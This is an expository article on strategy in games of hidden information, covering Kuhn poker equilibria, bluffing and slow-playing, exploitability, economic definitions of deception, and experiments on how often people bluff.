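# Strategic play in games with hidden information: concealment, unpredictability and counterfactual reasoning

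## What changes when players cannot see everything

In a game of imperfect information, or hidden information, players sometimes have to act without knowing everything that has happened so far. Poker is the usual example, since each player holds cards that nobody else can see. The same mathematics describes negotiations and auctions (Farina, 2024, *Foundations of extensive-form games*). Chess and Go are games of perfect information, because both players see the whole board. Small changes to the rules would turn chess into a game of imperfect information, such as covering some squares so that players cannot see enemy pieces there, or letting both players move at the same time (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*). Simultaneous moves count as hidden information because they amount to one player moving first and concealing the move.

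In ordinary chess, the best move depends only on the current position and what can follow from it, not on how the players got there. A computer with unlimited time could find that move by starting from every possible ending and working backward, choosing the best move at each step, until it reached the position on the board.

A card player who cannot see the opponent's cards has to consider many possible positions at once. In Texas hold'em poker, a player who has looked at their own two cards from a deck of fifty-two faces 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 possible opposing hands. Betting is best against some of those hands and folding against others, but the player has to pick one action for all of them. The likelihood of each hand also depends on what the opponent would have done with it earlier in the game.

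### A card game small enough to write out

The economist Roger Myerson devised a card game that fits on half a page, and Slantchev (2009), in *Game Theory*, uses it to introduce the vocabulary. Two players put a dollar each into a pot. Player 1 draws a card, red or black with equal chance, looks at it in private, and then folds or raises. After a fold player 1 shows the card: red wins the pot for player 1, black wins it for player 2. To raise, player 1 adds another dollar. Player 2 can then pass, which gives player 1 the pot, or meet the raise with another dollar, in which case player 1 shows the card and the colour again decides. Player 1's net winnings, in dollars, are these:

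- Black card (probability 1/2)
  - Player 1 folds: −1
  - Player 1 raises
    - Player 2 passes: +1
    - Player 2 meets: −2
- Red card (probability 1/2)
  - Player 1 folds: +1
  - Player 1 raises
    - Player 2 passes: +1
    - Player 2 meets: +2

A *history* is the full sequence of moves so far, including chance moves such as the draw of the card, whether or not the players saw them. "Black, raise" is a history, and so is the empty sequence before the draw. The game has eleven histories, and six of them end the game.

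An *information set* contains all the histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. Player 1 has two information sets, one for each colour, and each contains a single history. Player 2 has one, which contains both "black, raise" and "red, raise". The player must have the same available actions at every history in an information set. If player 2 had an extra option only after "black, raise", seeing that option would reveal the card.

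A *pure strategy* names one action for every information set a player has. Player 1 has four pure strategies (raise on both colours, raise on black only, raise on red only, fold on both) and player 2 has two. A strategy must name actions even for information sets that it will never reach because, as Slantchev explains, nobody can judge whether avoiding a branch was wise without knowing what would have happened on it.

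Players can randomise in two ways, which Slantchev explains with an analogy from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A pure strategy is like a book of instructions with one page per information set. A player using a *mixed strategy* picks one of these books at random before the game starts. A player using a *behavioural strategy* has a single book in which each page gives probabilities, and randomises at each decision. For example, player 1 uses a behavioural strategy by always raising on red and raising on black with probability 1/4. In the equivalent mixed strategy, player 1 picks "raise on both" with probability 1/4 and "raise on red only" with probability 3/4.

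Mixed and behavioural strategies are not always equivalent. Suppose a player chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and then chooses again. If the player tosses a coin beforehand to pick between the plans "left, left" and "right, right", the two moves always match, and each pair occurs half the time. No behavioural strategy can do this. If the player goes left with probability p at the first choice and q at the second, it would require pq = 1/2 and (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2. Together these give p + q = 1, but then pq is at most 1/4, which contradicts pq = 1/2.

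*Perfect recall*, which means that players never forget what they have done or learned, rules such cases out. All the histories in an information set then contain the same earlier actions by the player about to move. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that under perfect recall mixed and behavioural strategies can produce the same distributions over outcomes. Each new information set multiplies the number of pure strategies but adds only one probability distribution to a behavioural strategy. Programs for large games therefore work with behavioural strategies, and "strategy" without an adjective usually means a behavioural one.

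### Splitting the probability of getting somewhere

Keep the player 1 who raises on every red card and one black card in four, and let player 2 meet three raises in five. The history "black, raise, meet" then occurs with probability

1/2 × 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/40.

This product is the *reach probability* of the history. Player 1 controls only the factor 1/4. Chance and player 2 supply the rest, 1/2 × 3/5 = 3/10. In the notation of *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), the split for a player i at a history h reads

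π(h) = πᵢ(h) × π₋ᵢ(h),

where −i stands for everyone except player i, chance included. From player 2's side the same 3/40 splits differently, into an own part of 3/5 and an outside part of 1/8. When a player moves more than once on the way to a history, the own part is itself a product: somebody who takes the required action with probability 3/4 at each of two decisions has an own part of 9/16.

If player 1 stops raising on black, the own part and the reach probability both fall to 0, but the outside part is still 3/10. The outside part is the probability that play would reach "black, raise, meet" if player 1 did everything possible to get there. Game theorists call it the *counterfactual reach probability*.

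The outside part also determines what a player should believe. Under perfect recall the own part is identical for every history in an information set, so it cancels when the player compares them; *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) derives this from Bayes' theorem. Take player 2, who has just seen a raise. The outside part is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 for "black, raise" and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for "red, raise". Black cards therefore make up one fifth of all raises. Meeting the raise wins two dollars against black and loses two against red, which comes to

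1/5 × 2 − 4/5 × 2 = −1.20

on average. Passing costs only one dollar, so player 2 should pass.

If player 1 raises half of the black cards instead of a quarter, the outside parts become 1/4 and 1/2, and black makes up a third of the raises. Meeting now costs 67 cents on average, and player 2 should meet. In both cases player 2 has seen the same raise and faces the same payoffs. The only difference lies in what player 1 does with a card that player 2 cannot see. (How often player 1 *ought* to raise on black is a question about bluffing, which three-card poker answers in more detail.)

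### Rock-paper-scissors and the price of being predictable

Rock-paper-scissors is a very simple game with hidden information. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, and paper beats rock. The winner of a round gains one point and the loser loses one. Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, so each has a single information set. The game is *zero-sum* because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

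A *best response* is the strategy that scores the most against a fixed opponent strategy. Against somebody who always plays rock, the best response is paper, which wins every round. The three strategies below show how a player's losses to a best response depend on how often they play each move. The figures are average points per round for the player using each strategy.

| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Worst case |
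|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −0.25 in the second row arises because rock loses to paper in half the rounds and beats scissors in a quarter of them. Checking the three pure replies is enough because a mixture earns only a weighted average of their payoffs, so some pure strategy is always among the best responses. Randomising therefore gains nothing against a fixed opponent whose strategy is known. It protects against opponents who know, or can work out, one's own strategy.

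A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. If one player does this and the other always plays rock, they are not in equilibrium. Every strategy, including always playing rock, is a best response to the equal mix, but the player who is mixing would do better by always playing paper.

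John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928 explains why equilibrium and safety coincide in games like this. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. For finite two-player zero-sum games the theorem states that

maxₓ minᵧ u(x, y) = minᵧ maxₓ u(x, y).

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the opponent replies knowing it. On the right, the opponent commits first. The two sides differ if only pure strategies are allowed. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who must announce a move first gets −1, and a player who hears the opponent's move first gets +1. Once players may announce probabilities instead, both sides equal 0 and announcing first is no disadvantage. This common number is the *value* of the game. Schmid proves a consequence that matters for everything later: in two-player zero-sum games, the strategies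 that make up Nash equilibria are exactly the ones with the best worst case.

*Exploitability* measures the distance from that ideal. For a single strategy, it is the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against a best response, so the three rows of the table have exploitabilities of 1, 0.25 and 0. Conventions vary for a pair of strategies, which makes results tables easy to misread. If one player always plays rock and the other mixes equally, their exploitabilities are 1 and 0. NashConv is the sum, 1. *StratFormer* (2026) reports half of NashConv, which would be 0.5, and *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses the larger of the two exploitabilities, which is 1.

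### Why researchers aim at the worst case

Planning for the worst opponent makes sense when a player does not know whom they will face, even if most opponents are far from perfect. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that a program can maximise its average winnings directly only against a particular opponent or a known distribution of opponents, and there may be no such distribution to find. An equilibrium strategy does not need one, and a player who follows it and takes each seat half the time cannot lose on average to anybody. Rudolph and colleagues add that in complex games, strategies with low but positive exploitability tend to win reliably in practice.

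The guarantee holds only for two players with opposed interests. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers approach a crossroads and each decides whether to stop or go. It is an equilibrium for either driver to go while the other stops, but if each follows the equilibrium that favours them, both go and they crash. Equilibria are also harder to compute in general. Algorithms can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of the game, but with more players, or payoffs that do not sum to zero, the problem is PPAD-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method and most theorists doubt that one exists.

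Exploitability only measures how a program does against a best response, though, so programs of very different strength can have the same exploitability. Schmid compares a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to a best response, so they are equally exploitable.

Ranking programs by their wins against each other can be misleading in games with hidden information, because A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors tournament has ten opponents, of whom one always plays rock, one always plays paper and eight always play scissors. A newcomer who always plays rock draws once, loses once and wins eight times, an average of +0.7 per game, while one who picks each move at random with equal probability averages 0. The league table would rank a fully exploitable strategy far above the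 only unexploitable one. Elo ratings don't solve this, because they give each player one number and predict results from the difference, and no three numbers can represent a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports that such cycles also occur among Go programs and in records of human chess, so hidden information is not their only source.

Researchers still use head-to-head play mainly because computing an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree. This is becoming feasible for larger games. Rudolph and colleagues released code that computes exact exploitability for five games with millions of information sets in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. For still larger games, *Approximate exploitability* (2020) freezes a program's strategy and trains a second program to beat it. The attacker's winnings are a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability,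 since a better attacker might win more. On a set of deliberately bad poker strategies with known exploitabilities, the trained attacker matched the exact numbers in every case but one. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats head-to-head results as the standard measure for the largest games. *NashDreamer* (2026) also reports them, from a million games per pairing and seat, but only as evidence about the particular pool of opponents, which seems the right way to read them.

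### Three claims to test

Poker, Fog of War chess (in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to) and Stratego (a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces) are all relevant to the same three claims.

Hidden information makes predictability a disadvantage. A perfect chess player could publish every reply in advance and lose nothing, because games of perfect information always have an optimal strategy that never randomises. Even with hidden information, some decisions need no randomness. In Myerson's game, raising with a red card earns player 1 at least as much as folding, whatever player 2 does, so player 1 can raise on red every time. Players have to work out which decisions to randomise and with what probabilities.

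Hidden information also makes the value of an information set depend on the strategies that lead to it, so a program cannot score a poker situation from the visible cards and bets alone, as a chess program scores a position. Schmid shows that this matters even when computing a best response. In chess, the program needs only the opponent's future moves, but with hidden information it must first track the probabilities of the opponent's moves from the start of the game.

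The last claim, that a learner has to count branches its own strategy avoids, is the most open to dispute. If player 1 folds every card, red or black, they never see player 2 answer a raise, so they cannot tell from experience how often player 2 would have passed. Counterfactual regret minimization, for years the leading method for solving such games, deals with this by weighting each result by the outside part of the reach probability. Yet across 7,000 training runs, Rudolph and colleagues found that deep-learning versions of this method failed to outperform generic policy gradient methods, which learn from the games their current strategy produces.

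## How often to bluff in three-card poker

In Myerson's game, player 2 should pass if player 1 raises on a quarter of the black cards and meet the raise if player 1 raises on half of them. Neither rate can be part of an equilibrium. If player 2 always passes, player 1 should raise on every black card. But then player 2 should meet every raise, which means player 1 should stop raising on black cards, and player 2 should go back to passing.

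The cycle stops only when neither player gains by changing. Player 2 has nothing to gain when black cards make up a quarter of the raises, because meeting a raise then costs 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1 dollar on average, the same as passing. Player 1 produces that quarter by raising on every red card and one black card in three. Player 2 must also make player 1 indifferent between folding and raising on a black card. Folding loses 1 dollar. If player 2 meets a fraction m of raises, raising on black earns (1 − m) − 2m = 1 − 3m on average, which equals −1 when m = 2/3.

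This is the *indifference method*, in which we find how often one player should take an action by calculating the frequency that gives the other player the same expected payoff from each option. Player 1's bluffing rate therefore comes from player 2's payoffs, because player 2 would have no reason to randomise if they strictly preferred one action.

### The rules of Kuhn poker

Only one of Myerson's players has a secret. In 1950 Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, solved a game in which both do. Each player antes one chip and receives one card from a deck containing a Jack, a Queen and a King, with the King highest. The third card stays hidden. There is one round of betting, and the bet is one chip:

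- Player 1 checks (declines to bet)
  - Player 2 checks: the higher card wins 1
  - Player 2 bets
    - Player 1 folds: player 2 wins 1
    - Player 1 calls: the higher card wins 2
- Player 1 bets
  - Player 2 folds: player 1 wins 1
  - Player 2 calls: the higher card wins 2

With six possible deals and five betting sequences, a hand can play out in thirty ways. Each player has six information sets. Kuhn counted 27 pure strategies for player 1 and 64 for player 2, then reduced these to eight and four by removing moves that cannot help the player.

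Nobody should fold a King to a bet or call with a Jack. Player 2 should bet a King after Player 1 checks, since betting never wins less than checking. The Queen is a poor card to bet, because an opponent with a Jack will fold and one with a King will call. Player 1 does at least as well by checking the Queen and deciding later whether to call. This loses at most two chips to a King, the same as betting, and gives an opponent with a Jack the chance to bluff. Player 2 should also check a Queen after Player 1 checks.

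That leaves five decisions:

| Decision | Equilibrium probability |
|---|---|
| Player 1 bets a Jack | a, anywhere from 0 to 1/3 |
| Player 1 bets a King | 3a |
| Player 1 checks a Queen, then calls a bet | a + 1/3 |
| Player 2 bets a Jack after a check | 1/3 |
| Player 2 calls a bet with a Queen | 1/3 |

### Where the frequencies come from

A player who calls risks one chip to win three (the two antes and the opponent's bet), so calling with a Queen breaks even when one bet in four is a bluff. Player 1 achieves this ratio by betting three Kings for every Jack, which is why player 1 bets a Jack with probability a and a King with probability 3a. Player 2 bets every King after a check, so player 2 has to bet one Jack in three. If either player bluffed more often, the opponent would call with every Queen, and if they bluffed less often, the opponent would fold every Queen.

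The calling frequencies likewise make bluffs break even. A player who bluffs with a Jack risks one chip to win the two antes, so the bluff breaks even if the opponent folds a third of the time. When player 1 bluffs, player 2 has a King half the time and never folds it. Player 2 must therefore fold a Queen two-thirds of the time, because 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

When player 2 bluffs after a check, the sum depends on which cards player 1 checks. Player 1 checks every Queen and a fraction 1 − 3a of Kings. If c is the probability of calling with the Queen, the bluff breaks even when

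(1 − c) / (1 + 1 − 3a) = 1/3,

which gives c = a + 1/3. A player 1 who bets most Kings leaves mainly Queens among the checks, and those Queens have to call more often or player 2 could profitably bluff every Jack.

No condition determines the remaining unknown, a. If player 1 bets a King, player 2 folds a Jack and loses 1, but calls with a Queen a third of the time and loses 4/3 on average. If player 1 checks the King, player 2 bluffs with a Jack a third of the time and loses 4/3 on average, but checks a Queen and loses 1. Either way, player 1 wins 7/6 on average with the King.

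The value of the game follows from the three cards. A Jack loses 1 on average for player 1, whether player 1 checks or bluffs. A Queen loses 1 to a King if player 1 folds to the bet, and against a Jack it wins 1 two thirds of the time and loses 1 otherwise, so it averages (−1 + 1/3)/2 = −1/3. (Calling instead of folding gives the same average.) A King wins 7/6. Player 1 receives each card a third of the time, and

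(−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = −1/18.

Player 1 loses about five and a half chips per hundred hands. Kuhn attributed this to having to act first, though he noted that acting first seemed to be an advantage in one of John von Neumann's poker models. Finding the frequencies in this small game takes only fractions, but larger games require an algorithm such as counterfactual regret minimization.

### Checking the best card

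Setting a to its two extremes gives player 1 very different ways to play:

| | Bets Jack | Bets King | Calls with Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | never | never | 1/3 |
| a = 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a = 1/3 | 1/3 | always | 2/3 |

At a = 0 player 1 never bets first, so never bluffs. This doesn't reduce player 1's expected winnings, because player 2 learns nothing from a check that player 1 makes with every card, and if player 2 responds by betting with a Jack, player 1 may hold the King. Poker players call checking a strong hand to hide it among weaker ones *slow-playing*, and Kuhn called it underbidding. Bluffing instead hides a weak hand among strong ones. All of player 1's equilibrium strategies between the two extremes use both.

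Even in an equilibrium where player 1 never bets, player 2 has to plan to call a bet with a Queen one time in three, although play never reaches that information set. If player 2 planned to call less often, player 1 could gain by bluffing with Jacks, and if more often, by betting Kings.

Kuhn also varied the size of the bet and found that the balance between the two kinds of concealment was sensitive to it. With an ante of A chips and a bet of B, player 2 bluffs with a fraction B/(2A + B) of Jacks if the bet is less than twice the ante. If the bet is smaller than the ante, player 1 bets every King and bluffs with Jacks at that same rate, which is one in five for an ante of two and a bet of one. If the bet is between one and two times the ante, player 1 never bets first.

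With a King, player 1 can win extra money by betting, if player 2 calls with a Queen, or by checking, if player 2 bluffs with a Jack. As the bet grows, player 2 calls with a Queen less often and bluffs with a Jack more often. In the standard game, where the bet equals the ante, player 2 does each 1/3 of the time, and player 1 can either bet or check a King. Hidden information makes bluffing useful in many games, but not necessarily in this one once the bet reaches twice the ante: there is then an equilibrium without bluffing or randomising, in which player 1 always checks, player 2 bets only with a King, and the game is worth zero.

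Miao (2014), in *Sandbagging in One-Card Poker*, found that slow-playing does not become more valuable when player 1 can check and then raise player 2's bet. The game is still worth 1/18 to player 2, and player 1 can still check the top card with any probability, as long as the other frequencies are set to match.

### What it costs never to bluff

Now suppose that player 1 bets every King and never bets a Jack. Any bet then means player 1 has a King, so player 2 folds every Queen when facing a bet. Player 1 wins exactly 1 with a King and loses 1 with a Jack.

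The Queen takes a little more work. After a check, a player 2 who holds a Jack knows that player 1 has the Queen. Let player 1 call with probability c. Against a King, the Queen loses 1 + c on average. Against a Jack, it wins 1 if player 2 checks and averages 2c − (1 − c) = 3c − 1 if player 2 bluffs, so player 2 bluffs whenever c is below 2/3. The Queen's overall average is c − 1 below that point and −c/2 above it. Player 1 therefore does best at c = 2/3, where the Queen averages −1/3. In total,

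(−1 − 1/3 + 1) / 3 = −1/9,

twice the equilibrium loss.

This honest strategy differs from the equilibrium at a = 1/3 only in how player 1 plays a Jack, yet player 1 loses one chip on average with a Jack in both cases. The difference in winnings comes entirely from the King, which wins 7/6 chips on average when player 2 sometimes calls with a Queen, but only 1 when player 2 always folds it. Player 1 holds the King in a third of hands, so the extra 1/6 of a chip adds 1/18 of a chip per hand. In equilibrium, bluffing with a Jack does no better than checking it, but bluffing makes money overall because it leads player 2 to call some of player 1's strong hands.

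Never bluffing hurts player 2 even more. If player 2 bets only Kings after a check, player 1 folds every Queen to a bet, and player 1's average result with a Queen rises from −1/3 to 0 because player 2 no longer bluffs with a Jack. Player 1's overall average becomes (−1 + 0 + 7/6)/3 = +1/18. Player 2's advantage of 1/18 therefore becomes a loss of the same size, which player 2 cannot recover by calling more or less often.

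In both seats the loss appears only if the opponent adjusts. An honest player 1 who calls with two Queens in three still loses just 1/18 to a player 2 who keeps calling with one Queen in three. (Spotting such a player and profiting from them is a separate problem.)

Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave two reasons for bluffing in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book that founded the field. A player may want to look strong when weak, to win a pot with a bad hand, or to look weak when strong, because opponents who know the player sometimes bluffs will call bets they should have folded to. Kuhn's game lets us calculate both gains. If player 2 folds every Queen, a Jack that bets wins 1 chip half the time and loses 2 half the time. That is an average loss of 1/2, compared with 1 for checking, so the bluff gains half a chip directly. If player 2 instead calls with one Queen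 in three, the direct gain disappears and only the extra sixth of a chip for the King remains.

Ferguson and Ferguson's *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* recounts that Émile Borel had already analysed a form of poker in 1938. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's equilibrium, the first player bets high and low hands and checks the ones in between. The player bluffs with the low hands every time, without randomizing. This works because the cards are dealt at random from a whole range of hands, and the opponent cannot see whether a bet comes from the top or the bottom of that range. Kuhn's game has only one kind of Jack, so a player who holds it has to choose at random whether to bluff.

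Von Neumann and Morgenstern's equilibrium disappears if the first player can choose among many bet sizes, as Norman shows in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*. Norman offers a solution for that case in which a player with a low hand does randomise.

### Whether a bluff deceives anybody

In equilibrium, player 2 knows that exactly a quarter of player 1's bets come from a Jack. Because player 2 could work out this proportion in advance, it is odd to say that player 1 is deceiving them. Whether player 1 is doing so depends on the definition of deception, and economists have used more than one.

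*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts with the Allies' 1944 deception, in which they feigned an attack on Calais and landed in Normandy. In the paper's model, a sender announces which of two actions they intend to take, then both sender and receiver act simultaneously in a zero-sum game. The announcement has a plain meaning and doesn't itself affect payoffs, so the sender can lie. In a standard equilibrium, the announcement accomplishes nothing, and "no one is fooled by it", according to Crawford's 2001 slides on the same model. An informative announcement would help the receiver and therefore hurt the sender, so the sender makes it uninformative and the receiver ignores it.

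Yet Crawford (2019) points out in *Deceived while Rational?* that deception does succeed in practice, even between enemies. He attributes this to people who are not fully strategic. Some senders always tell the truth or always lie, and some receivers always believe what they hear or always assume the opposite. Fully rational players can exploit these people, and in some of the leading cases nobody fools the rational players.

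On this account, being fooled means having the wrong idea of how the other person plays. Player 2 has exactly the right idea in Kuhn's equilibrium, so the bluff would not fool them. But Crawford's model is about free messages about intentions, while a poker bet concerns a hidden card and puts a chip at risk. The bet also carries information. A player 2 with a Queen starts out thinking that a King and a Jack are equally likely, and after a bet should put the probability of a King at 3/4.

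*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) defines a lie as a message with an accepted meaning that the sender believes to be false. Betting a chip has no accepted meaning, so a bluff is not a lie, although saying "I have a King" while holding a Jack would be. Deception does not require words. A message or action deceives if it leaves the receiver with beliefs farther from the truth than some other available message would have.

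To apply this to Kuhn poker, take a = 1/6 and suppose player 1 has the Jack and player 2 the Queen. Player 1 checks 5/6 of Jacks and 1/2 of Kings, so after a check player 2 should believe in the Jack with probability

(5/6) / (5/6 + 1/2) = 5/8.

When player 2 holds the Queen and player 1 bets, player 2 gives the Jack a probability of 1/4. Betting the Jack is therefore deceptive, because it moves player 2's belief away from the truth. Slow-playing the King is deceptive too, since player 2 gives the King a probability of only 3/8 after a check, compared with 3/4 after a bet. Whether the bluff deceives player 2 depends on player 2's card. If player 2 holds the King, a bet reveals the Jack, because player 1 never bets a Queen.

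By Sobel's definition, an action does *damage* only if it leads the receiver to a worse decision than another action would have. The bluff does damage when player 2 holds a Queen. Player 2 would have won one chip after a check, but after the bet wins two chips a third of the time and loses one otherwise, which averages to zero. When player 2 holds a King, player 1 loses one more chip by bluffing than by checking. The two cases are equally likely, so the bluff breaks even.

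Sobel's definition seems to fit poker better, because a player can know an opponent's strategy perfectly and still be misled about a particular card. Sobel says that equilibria of this kind are "typically deceptive". Player 2 still plays better by taking bets into account than by ignoring them, because three of every four bets come from Kings.

### How often people bluff

In *Blind Stealing*, Van Essen and Wooders (2013) tested whether experience brings people closer to equilibrium. They recruited 34 students who had played poker online for more than two years on average and 42 students without poker experience. Students played only against others in their own group.

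The game used one ace and three kings. The small blind anted one chip, the big blind anted two, and each player received one card. The small blind could fold or bet three more chips, and the big blind could then fold or call for two more. After a call, an ace won the pot of eight chips, and two kings split it. Both players should always play an ace, so the interesting decisions come with a king. In equilibrium, the small blind bluffs with half of their kings and the big blind calls with three quarters of theirs.

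Each pair played up to 200 hands and swapped positions after every hand. One of the two then won $50, and each player's chance of winning was proportional to their chips. This made a player's attitude to risk irrelevant, because chips affected only the chance of winning and the prize was fixed.

| | Bluffs with a king | Calls with a king |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 75% |
| Poker players, hands 1–100 | 65.5% | 73.3% |
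| Poker players, hands 101–200 | 65.7% | 75.3% |
| Students, hands 1–100 | 72.5% | 79.9% |
| Students, hands 101–200 | 65.3% | 77.0% |

Both the poker players and the students bluffed too often. The poker players called at almost exactly the right rate, while the students called too often at first. By the second half, Van Essen and Wooders could no longer tell the two groups' average rates apart, so the students had learned in a hundred hands of this small game roughly what the poker players already knew.

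Individual players varied widely around the group averages. In the first hundred hands, Van Essen and Wooders could reject the equilibrium bluffing rate for 18 of the 34 poker players and 30 of the 42 students, and the equilibrium calling rate for 13 of the poker players and 19 of the students. Chance alone would produce about two rejections in each group. Three students always bluffed with a king, and four always called with one. The poker players' average calling rate was close to equilibrium partly because those who called too much offset those who called too little.

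The persistent overbluffing is less puzzling once we work out what it cost. Against a big blind who calls with three quarters of their kings, bluffing and folding earn the same, so a small blind who bluffs too much loses nothing. It was up to the big blind to punish this by calling every time. At the poker players' average bluffing rate, calling with a king instead of folding gains

1/2 × 0.656 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 0.156

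chips per hand, counting all the hands in which the small blind bluffs or bets an ace against a king. The big blinds already called about three quarters of the time, so calling every time would have added only about 0.04. Over the hundred hands that each person played as big blind, that is four chips, or roughly one dollar of expected prize money. Few people would notice an error that small from the results of play.

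Van Essen and Wooders deliberately used the vocabulary and layout of Texas hold'em, which may have helped the experienced group. They contrast their findings with those of Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley, who in 2010 gave professional poker and soccer players an abstract game and found no sign that their skill at being unpredictable carried over. Van Essen and Wooders also collected records of online games played by some of their own poker players, and found that those who bet aggressively online did so in the laboratory too. The players brought personal habits as well as skill to the new game, though its equilibrium gave no reason for those habits.

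## Two games in which a player gives something up for a situation that did not occur

In Kuhn poker, an equilibrium bluff with a Jack breaks even, so the player gives up nothing. In two other small games, a player who already knows which situation has arisen seems to do best by accepting a loss for the sake of a situation that did not arise. The first game is about a naval attack, and the loss disappears if the opponent also plays well. The second is about a hidden card. The loss there is real, and people disagree about whether a player should accept it.

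### Sailing into a storm

Craig Gidney devised the game *stormy fate* in 2014. An attacker gives up 11 points to learn whether the sea will be stormy or calm, and then attacks a city by land or by sea. Storm and calm are equally likely. The defender sees where the attack is coming from but doesn't know whether there was a storm, and then either runs or fights.

If the defender runs, the attacker takes the city, worth 20 points. The city's walls hold off any land attack if the defender stays to fight. In calm weather, a fleet beats a defender who fights, which earns the attacker 10 points for the battle as well as 20 for the city. Sailing through a storm costs the attacker 10 points, and a defender who fights the battered fleet wins, which costs the attacker another 10. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker's totals are these:

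| | Defender runs | Defender fights |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, attack by land | +9 | −11 |
| Storm, attack by sea | −1 | −31 |
| Calm, attack by land | +9 | −11 |
| Calm, attack by sea | +9 | +19 |

Two of the four decisions are easy. The defender should fight every land attack, because that holds the attacker to −11. The attacker should then always sail in calm weather, which earns at least 9.

That leaves the attacker's decision in a storm and the defender's decision when a fleet appears. Let s be the probability that the attacker sails in a storm. If the defender runs from every fleet, the attacker averages

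1/2 × [−1 × s − 11 × (1 − s)] + 1/2 × 9 = −1 + 5s,

and if the defender fights every fleet, the attacker averages

1/2 × [−31 × s − 11 × (1 − s)] + 1/2 × 19 = 4 − 10s.

The attacker can only count on the smaller of these two averages. That is −1 for an attacker who never sails in a storm and −6 for one who always does. In the first case, the defender knows that every fleet had a calm crossing and will run from it. The best guarantee is 2/3 of a point, at s = 1/3, where the two averages are equal.

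At that rate, a quarter of all fleets have been battered by a storm. Compared with running, fighting leaves the defender 30 points better off against a battered fleet and 10 points worse off against a fresh one, so the two choices are equally good on average.

### What the attack in the storm costs

Always fighting is a best response to the strategy above. Against a defender who does that, an attacker who knows there will be a storm earns −11 by attacking by land and −31 by sailing. So one time in three, this attacker seems to lose 20 points and a fleet needlessly. The sacrifice seems to make sense only because it persuades defenders to fight in calm weather, when the attacker wants them to. It isn't meant to frighten this defender, who will fight anyway.

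But always fighting is only one of the defender's best responses, and it isn't an equilibrium strategy. The indifference method from Kuhn poker gives the equilibrium. If the defender runs from a fleet with probability r, the attacker's average payoff from sailing in a storm is −r − 31(1 − r) = 30r − 31. At r = 2/3, this equals the −11 from a land attack. The next table shows the results for an attacker who sails in a third of storms against three defenders, all of whom fight on land.

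| Defender's answer to a fleet | Attacker's average in a storm | Attacker's average in calm weather | Overall average | Most any attacker could earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fights | −17 2/3 | +19 | 2/3 | 4 |
| Always runs | −7 2/3 | +9 | 2/3 | 4 |
| Runs 2/3 of the time | −11 | +12 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Sailing into the storm earns the same as the land attack against the equilibrium defender, and it gains 10 points against a defender who always runs. It is a sacrifice only against a defender who fights too often. An attacker who knew the defender did this should stop sailing in storms, which would raise the overall average from 2/3 to 4. An attacker who doesn't know can treat the 20 points given up as insurance, because never sailing in storms earns 4 against a defender who always fights but −1 against one who always runs.

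The loss disappears in equilibrium because each player's strategy must be a best response to the other's. Suppose a player sometimes chooses the worse of two actions at an information set that play reaches. Always choosing the better action there would raise the player's average payoff for the whole game, so the original strategy isn't a best response. The gain is the difference between the two actions' payoffs multiplied by the probability of reaching that point and choosing the worse action. For the attacker facing constant fighting, this is 20 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 3 1/3, the gap between 2/3 and 4.

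This holds in every Nash equilibrium, including those of games that are not zero-sum. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) points out that in two-player zero-sum games, a player also gains nothing by being a *Stackelberg leader*, who announces a strategy before the opponent replies. This follows from the minimax theorem. The attacker could publish the figure of one storm in three and lose nothing, and needs no binding promise to keep to it if the defender plays the equilibrium.

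### A card worth showing

In Scott Garrabrant's card game, one player, the holder, receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low and may show it to the other player, the guesser. The guesser then announces a probability p that the card is high. The holder loses p² dollars whatever the card is, and so wants the guesser to think it is low. The guesser loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high.

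The guesser does best by being honest. With a true belief of q that the card is high, the guesser's average loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q.

A holder who never shows the card leaves the guesser at 1/2 and loses 25 cents with either card. A holder who shows every low card loses nothing with those, but then the guesser takes silence to mean a high card and announces 1, which costs the holder a dollar. The average is 50 cents. Strategies in between have intermediate results:

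| Share of low cards shown | Guess after silence | Holder's loss after silence | Holder's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Half | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

So before seeing the card, the holder would like to be someone who never shows it. But if the card is low, showing it costs nothing, while staying silent costs at least 25 cents. Staying silent is a real sacrifice, unlike the attack in the storm, because it loses money even against a guesser who responds perfectly.

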